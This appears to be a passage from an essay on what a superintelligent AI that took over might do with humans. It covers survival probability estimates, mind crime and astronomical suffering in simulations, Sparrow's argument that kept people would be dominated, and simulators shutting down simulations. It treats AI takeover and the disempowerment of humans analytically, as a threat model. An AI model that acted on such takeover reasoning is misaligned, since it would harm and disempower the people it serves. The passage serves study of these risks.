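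The 85 percent covers both kindness and compensation from aliens, simulators or humans in other branches. In the comments, Greenblatt put the chance of sufficient kindness at roughly 50 percent. For the total to reach 85 percent, one of the other motives has to be present in 70 percent of the cases where the AI isn't kind enough. Someone who accepted his figure for kindness but gave no weight to the other motives would multiply 0.5 by 0.8 and get a 40 percent chance that a small motivation protects people from industrial growth.

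The commenter with the example about stars followed the same reasoning but couldn't put the chance of even a little concern above 10 to 15 percent. They gave about 1 percent to a preference from training, 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 percent to dealings with aliens. At the top of the range, 0.15 × 0.8 gives a 12 percent chance of protection, compared with Greenblatt's 70 percent.

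Much of this gap comes from the 1 percent estimate for training. The commenter thinks that making an AI care lastingly about humans would require alignment work to go very well, in which case the AI wouldn't have taken over. This would be persuasive for a strong concern, but an AI that gave people only a billionth of its concern would have almost as much reason to take over as one that didn't care at all, so a takeover is little evidence against a slight concern. The 50 percent estimate may still be too high, since the AI would have to care about existing people and continue to do so after long reflection.

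Soares wasn't sure he would put the probability that people simply end up dead, apart from copies sold to distant aliens, above 90 percent. Levin, who also commented on Greenblatt's notes, expects an AI to kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so an AI that didn't want to kill them would have to disempower them first, and one that didn't mind killing them would kill almost everyone. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

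Unlike Greenblatt's figures, Levin's main forecast doesn't assume a takeover. It gives a 63 percent chance that a superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die.

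The 89 percent seems to come from counting a takeover only when more than 1 percent of people die. If about half of people die in the middle cases, the expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33 percentage points out of 37, or 89 percent. But an AI that took over and spared nearly everyone would belong in the other 63 percent. If such takeovers made up 10 of those 63 points, the expected share of people who die given a takeover would fall to 33 out of 47, or about 70 percent.

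## Whether being kept would be good for those who are kept

Greenblatt and Levin estimate how many people an AI would leave alive, but not how well those people would live. Most of us would first want survival, meaning that the same individuals go on living. We would also care about welfare, meaning how well our lives went for us, and freedom, meaning roughly how far we rather than our keeper decided what happened in our lives. A family dog survives and lives well without much freedom, while a castaway takes orders from nobody but may be starving.

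An AI can have a reason to keep people alive without having a reason to treat them well. If it wants visiting aliens to find its makers alive, for example, the makers need only be alive, and perhaps look healthy, when the aliens arrive. Making them comfortable would take few extra resources, but an AI that didn't value their comfort would provide it only if contented people served its purpose better than miserable ones.

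### Mind crime

The weaker agents in most danger may be those the powerful agent creates inside its own computations for research, prediction or threats. If they are conscious, harming them is what Bostrom calls mind crime.

This could happen even if the AI isn't cruel. Yudkowsky points out that the best model for predicting a human might be detailed enough to be a person. An AI that models alien civilizations might create conscious aliens in the same way, and some of the AI's own working parts might be conscious.

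Even an AI that wanted to treat living people well might commit mind crime while working out how. For example, it might simulate a city of a million people under 10,000 different arrangements to find the best one. That would create ten billion simulated citizens, nearly all of them living under arrangements the AI later rejected.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, doubted that mind crime belonged among the worst failures the book describes, because it doesn't stop humans from going about their lives. It doesn't, but a future in which every living person survives and prospers could still contain far more simulated victims than living people.

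These victims would also be hard to help. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that someone could create, imprison, copy and kill digital minds without anyone outside the computer noticing. It suggests a digital inspector that searches private hardware, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of everything else. This might work in a society that can compel computer owners to admit inspectors, but nobody could compel a powerful agent to admit one.

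### How many minds could suffer

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) lists several reasons an advanced civilization might simulate minds that suffer. It might rerun evolution on many kinds of planets to estimate what aliens are like, and most of the simulated animals would die in pain soon after birth. It might simulate nature because it found nature beautiful. In a war, it might plan as game-playing programs do, by simulating a great many ways the fighting could go, and accurate simulations might need soldiers who feel pain.

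He also worries that an AI might find it useful to run vast numbers of "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that learn from something like pain. He argues that even a paperclip maximizer would want to do science, experiment on sentient creatures, and build intelligent robots to run its mines and factories.

Living things on a planet use only a tiny fraction of their star's energy. A civilization that used much more could run so many minds that total suffering would probably rise unless suffering was extremely rare among them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. Even if only one in a trillion of these were miserable, there would be ten trillion miserable minds, about a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived.

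Tomasik estimates about a 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. The estimate counts only suffering, so it includes futures with vastly more happiness and slightly more misery. He thinks some paperclip maximizers would cause more suffering than a friendly AI and others less. He suspects that our descendants would be more likely than aliens to create simulations that suffer as we do, because our descendants would tend to simulate minds like their own. An AI that was fond of human-like things could therefore increase the risk of such suffering.

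### Whether simulated minds can suffer

All these numbers depend on whether a computation can be conscious. Greene (2018) reports in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that most philosophers of mind accept substrate independence, the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the silicon carries out the right processes. Bostrom and Shulman accept it too, but they think significant consciousness requires significant computation, so a crude character in a crowd scene would probably feel little or nothing.

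Others doubt that a simulated mind would be conscious. John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary computer could simulate a brain perfectly and experience almost nothing. Bostrom and Shulman reject this theory because it allows consciousness to vary independently of everything a mind can do, including talk about being conscious.

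Some people would count far more things as conscious. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that even automated stock trading might be conscious to some degree. Consciousness may not settle the moral question either, since some accounts of moral status don't require it, as *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out.

If Searle is right that running a program isn't enough to produce a mind, an AI could run any number of research simulations without hurting anyone. But uploading people, which means scanning them and running the scans, would then save nobody. Uploading takes fewer resources than any other way to keep people living, and it works only if simulated people are conscious, in which case research simulations could make them suffer.

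*The Interests of Digital Minds* compares our uncertainty to that of two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. Being unsure whether someone is inside is a poor reason to release the gas. This argument should persuade anyone who cares about the person who may be inside, but an indifferent AI has no reason to check.

### Trading extinction for suffering

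Turchin, Chakrabarti and others have urged future AIs to keep people because people might be useful. An AI that took this advice without caring about people might keep them in terrible conditions for a very long time, in which case the advice would have replaced a risk of extinction with a risk of lasting suffering.

Sotala and Gloor argue that some lives are worse than death. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated conditions such as incontinence or dependence on a feeding tube as worse than dying. These patients were mostly judging conditions they had not experienced, and people often adapt better than they expect. But some people with such conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

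In a simple calculation that Sotala and Gloor use, a mostly happy life counts as +1, no life as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. Being kept is then better than extinction if more than half of the kept lives are happy. If an unhappy life is instead b times as bad as a happy life is good, and a share g of the kept lives are happy, being kept is better when

g > b / (1 + b).

If b is 10, about 91 percent of the lives would have to be happy. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject any arrangement likely to include torture.

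Some people think it matters more to help those who exist than to create new happy people. They would see a strong case for an AI keeping today's population in decent conditions, but almost none for it killing everybody and running a trillion happy simulations. They would object strongly if even a small fraction of the simulated people suffered.

The usual reply to the objection is that many kept lives would be worth living. An AI that wants to see how people normally behave has to let them behave normally, and one that keeps people to show its good character gains little if they are visibly miserable. Most of the motives discussed so far give an AI no reason to cause suffering for its own sake. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that agents cause on purpose from suffering that is a side effect of their plans. Apart from threats and some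 experiments, most of the dangers to kept people are side effects. A keeper with even a slight concern for people could prevent many of these side effects using very few resources.

This reply is reasonable for biological humans whom an AI leaves more or less where they are. It is weaker for simulated people, whom an AI can create, copy and rerun in any condition. Much also depends on whether people could choose to die. If they could, few would have to endure a life they considered worse than death, though some might lack the means or the courage. An AI that needed its subjects might prevent them from dying, or restart a simulated person from an earlier copy.

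The objection is therefore a reason to be careful about which motives people encourage. Matolcsi's proposed reward goes to AIs that let people live freely on Earth, so an AI couldn't earn it in full by keeping them in tanks. Appealing to people's value as data or as hostages involves no such condition.

### Living at another's discretion

Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it treated them very well. His argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Its best-known living defender, Philip Pettit, says that one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger agent to consider the weaker one's interests and opinions.

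An agent can dominate others without interfering with them. A dog with a kind owner may roam the house, but only because the owner allows it. On a rival view, often called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. Sparrow thinks this view has led writers on friendly AI to worry about what an AI would want to do to us and neglect what it could do to us.

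Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator with arbitrary power over us, even if it interfered only when this was in our interests. Laws are compatible with freedom when citizens can challenge them and, in the last resort, overthrow the government. People couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, so even if it consulted them about everything, it would be doing so by choice.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" for freedom, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

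If Sparrow is right, even people whom a powerful agent left alone would be unfree, because it could still interfere whenever it chose. Every outcome in which such an agent keeps people alive would therefore involve domination, unless it gave up some of its power. Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider whether to build superintelligence. That doesn't imply that people already under its control would be better off dead, and he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

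A binding commitment might remove the AI's discretion. But Sparrow argues that even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us is insufficient, because it still could if it wanted to. For people to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against them, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that humans could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind with fixed desires would be a genuine agent. He adds that fixing its motives would be dangerous if it was wrong about our interests.

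Matolcsi's plan avoids the first difficulty because the AI rewrites itself in the hope of a reward, so humans don't have to overpower it. The second seems minor, since many people are incapable of wanting to torture their children and are still agents. The danger of locking in the wrong idea of our interests is more serious. An AI could reduce it by binding itself to obey people's decisions about their own affairs, including later changes of mind, rather than to follow a fixed account of what is good for them. People would then have something like the power of challenge that Pettit requires.

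Such a commitment would answer most of Sparrow's argument, but people might still fail the eyeball test. They couldn't read a superintelligence's code well enough to be sure that it had bound itself, so they might go on flattering an AI that could no longer hurt them.

### When the motive ends

A commitment also matters because the original motive may not last. Once farmers had tractors, many sold their horses for slaughter, although chimpanzees that laboratories no longer needed went to sanctuaries. Once kept people stop being useful, their fate depends on whether the keeper has any other reason to look after them. If it has none, they are back in the position Soares described, facing an indifferent AI that can use their resources elsewhere.

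Simulated people could disappear without warning. Greene argues that if we live in a simulation, some of our research might cause the simulators to shut it down. Suppose the simulators are historians who want to know what caused the First World War. They run a huge number of histories with slightly different starting points and look for patterns. If the people in one of these histories discover that they are simulated and behave differently as a result, the historians can no longer learn anything about the real past from it, and the simplest thing to do is end it.

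In 2012 physicists at the University of Washington described a way to look for such evidence. A simulation that divided space into a grid might leave traces in the pattern of high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares the search to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. Finding traces might be fatal, and finding none would tell us little because a better simulation wouldn't show any.

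Even a small risk can matter. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that we are simulated, a 50 percent chance that such a simulation is for research, a one in 1,000 chance that the experiment would then find traces of it, and a 50 percent chance that the simulators would respond by shutting us down. Together, these give a one in 20,000 chance that the experiment would get us shut down. Greene thinks physicists would not have run the Large Hadron Collider with even a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the world unless the rewards were extreme.

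Greene sees a similar danger in running ancestor simulations because, as Bostrom noted, simulators might end any simulation whose inhabitants were about to start their own. Greene imagines a programmer, Margaret, who can simulate her own past millions of times but has set the program to end any simulation in which the simulated Margaret runs it too. If she decides to run the program, she should expect that the original Margaret did too, so she is almost certainly a copy about to be deleted. If she decides not to, the original probably didn't either, and she is probably real. A powerful agent that reasoned this way might never simulate its ancestors.

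Simulators could, however, respond to a discovery without shutting the simulation down. Greene argues that changing a simulation would ruin it for research, which is plausible for large changes, such as altering the laws of physics or making people no longer want to build computers. But to hide traces of the simulation in cosmic rays, the simulators would only have to alter the readings of a few detectors, much as Bostrom imagines them editing the memory of someone who notices an error. That would disturb the simulated history less than the discovery would. Simulators who wanted entertainment might enjoy watching people find out. Greene also considers that people might wake up in a paradise after the shutdown, but thinks we know too little about the simulators' morals to count on it.

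If Greene is right about research simulations, the people in them are safe only while they don't know what they are being used for. The same would be true of real humans living on observed planets under a fake sky.

### Life under different keepers

| Motive | Likely welfare | Likely freedom | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Enough to keep people working | Little during work, perhaps some outside it | A better machine |
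| Research | Whatever the experiment requires | Apparent freedom at most | An answer, or a spoiled experiment |
| Curiosity | Mixed, since misfortune can be interesting | Considerable if the keeper wants to see what people do by themselves | Boredom |
| Amusement | Good for favorites, bad for those whose troubles make a good story | Little, since the keeper chooses the story | Better entertainment |
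| Concern | Good if the keeper understands what people want | Anything from a pet's to full self-government | A change in the keeper's values |

Labour might be tolerable for biological workers, who work better when they are healthy. Uploaded workers could fare much worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could copy one unusually compliant mind to create an enormous exploited underclass. An AI that needed eight billion workers could run eight billion copies of the most obedient person and have no use for anyone else. Every copy might consent, but Bostrom and Shulman don't think engineered consent is enough. They would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it approved of being created.

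Those who are kept may be unable to tell whether their keeper is curious or doing research. A researcher wants the answer to a particular question and will arrange people's lives to get it, while a curious observer may be content to see what they do next.

A keeper who wanted amusement could avoid causing real suffering by using actors. Bostrom and Shulman would allow digital actors with good lives to play characters in pain, just as we allow human actors to. But they add that an actor who imagined a character in enough detail might create a second mind that really suffered, even while the actor felt fine. A keeper who cared only about the performance would have no reason to check for such a mind.

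People have the best prospects under a keeper that cares about them, though one that cares only slightly might provide a shelter and nothing more. An affectionate owner could also give people more welfare but less freedom than a curious observer would. Of these motives, only Christiano's version of concern, caring about what weaker agents themselves want, gives an AI a direct reason to bind itself, because most people would rather not live at its mercy.
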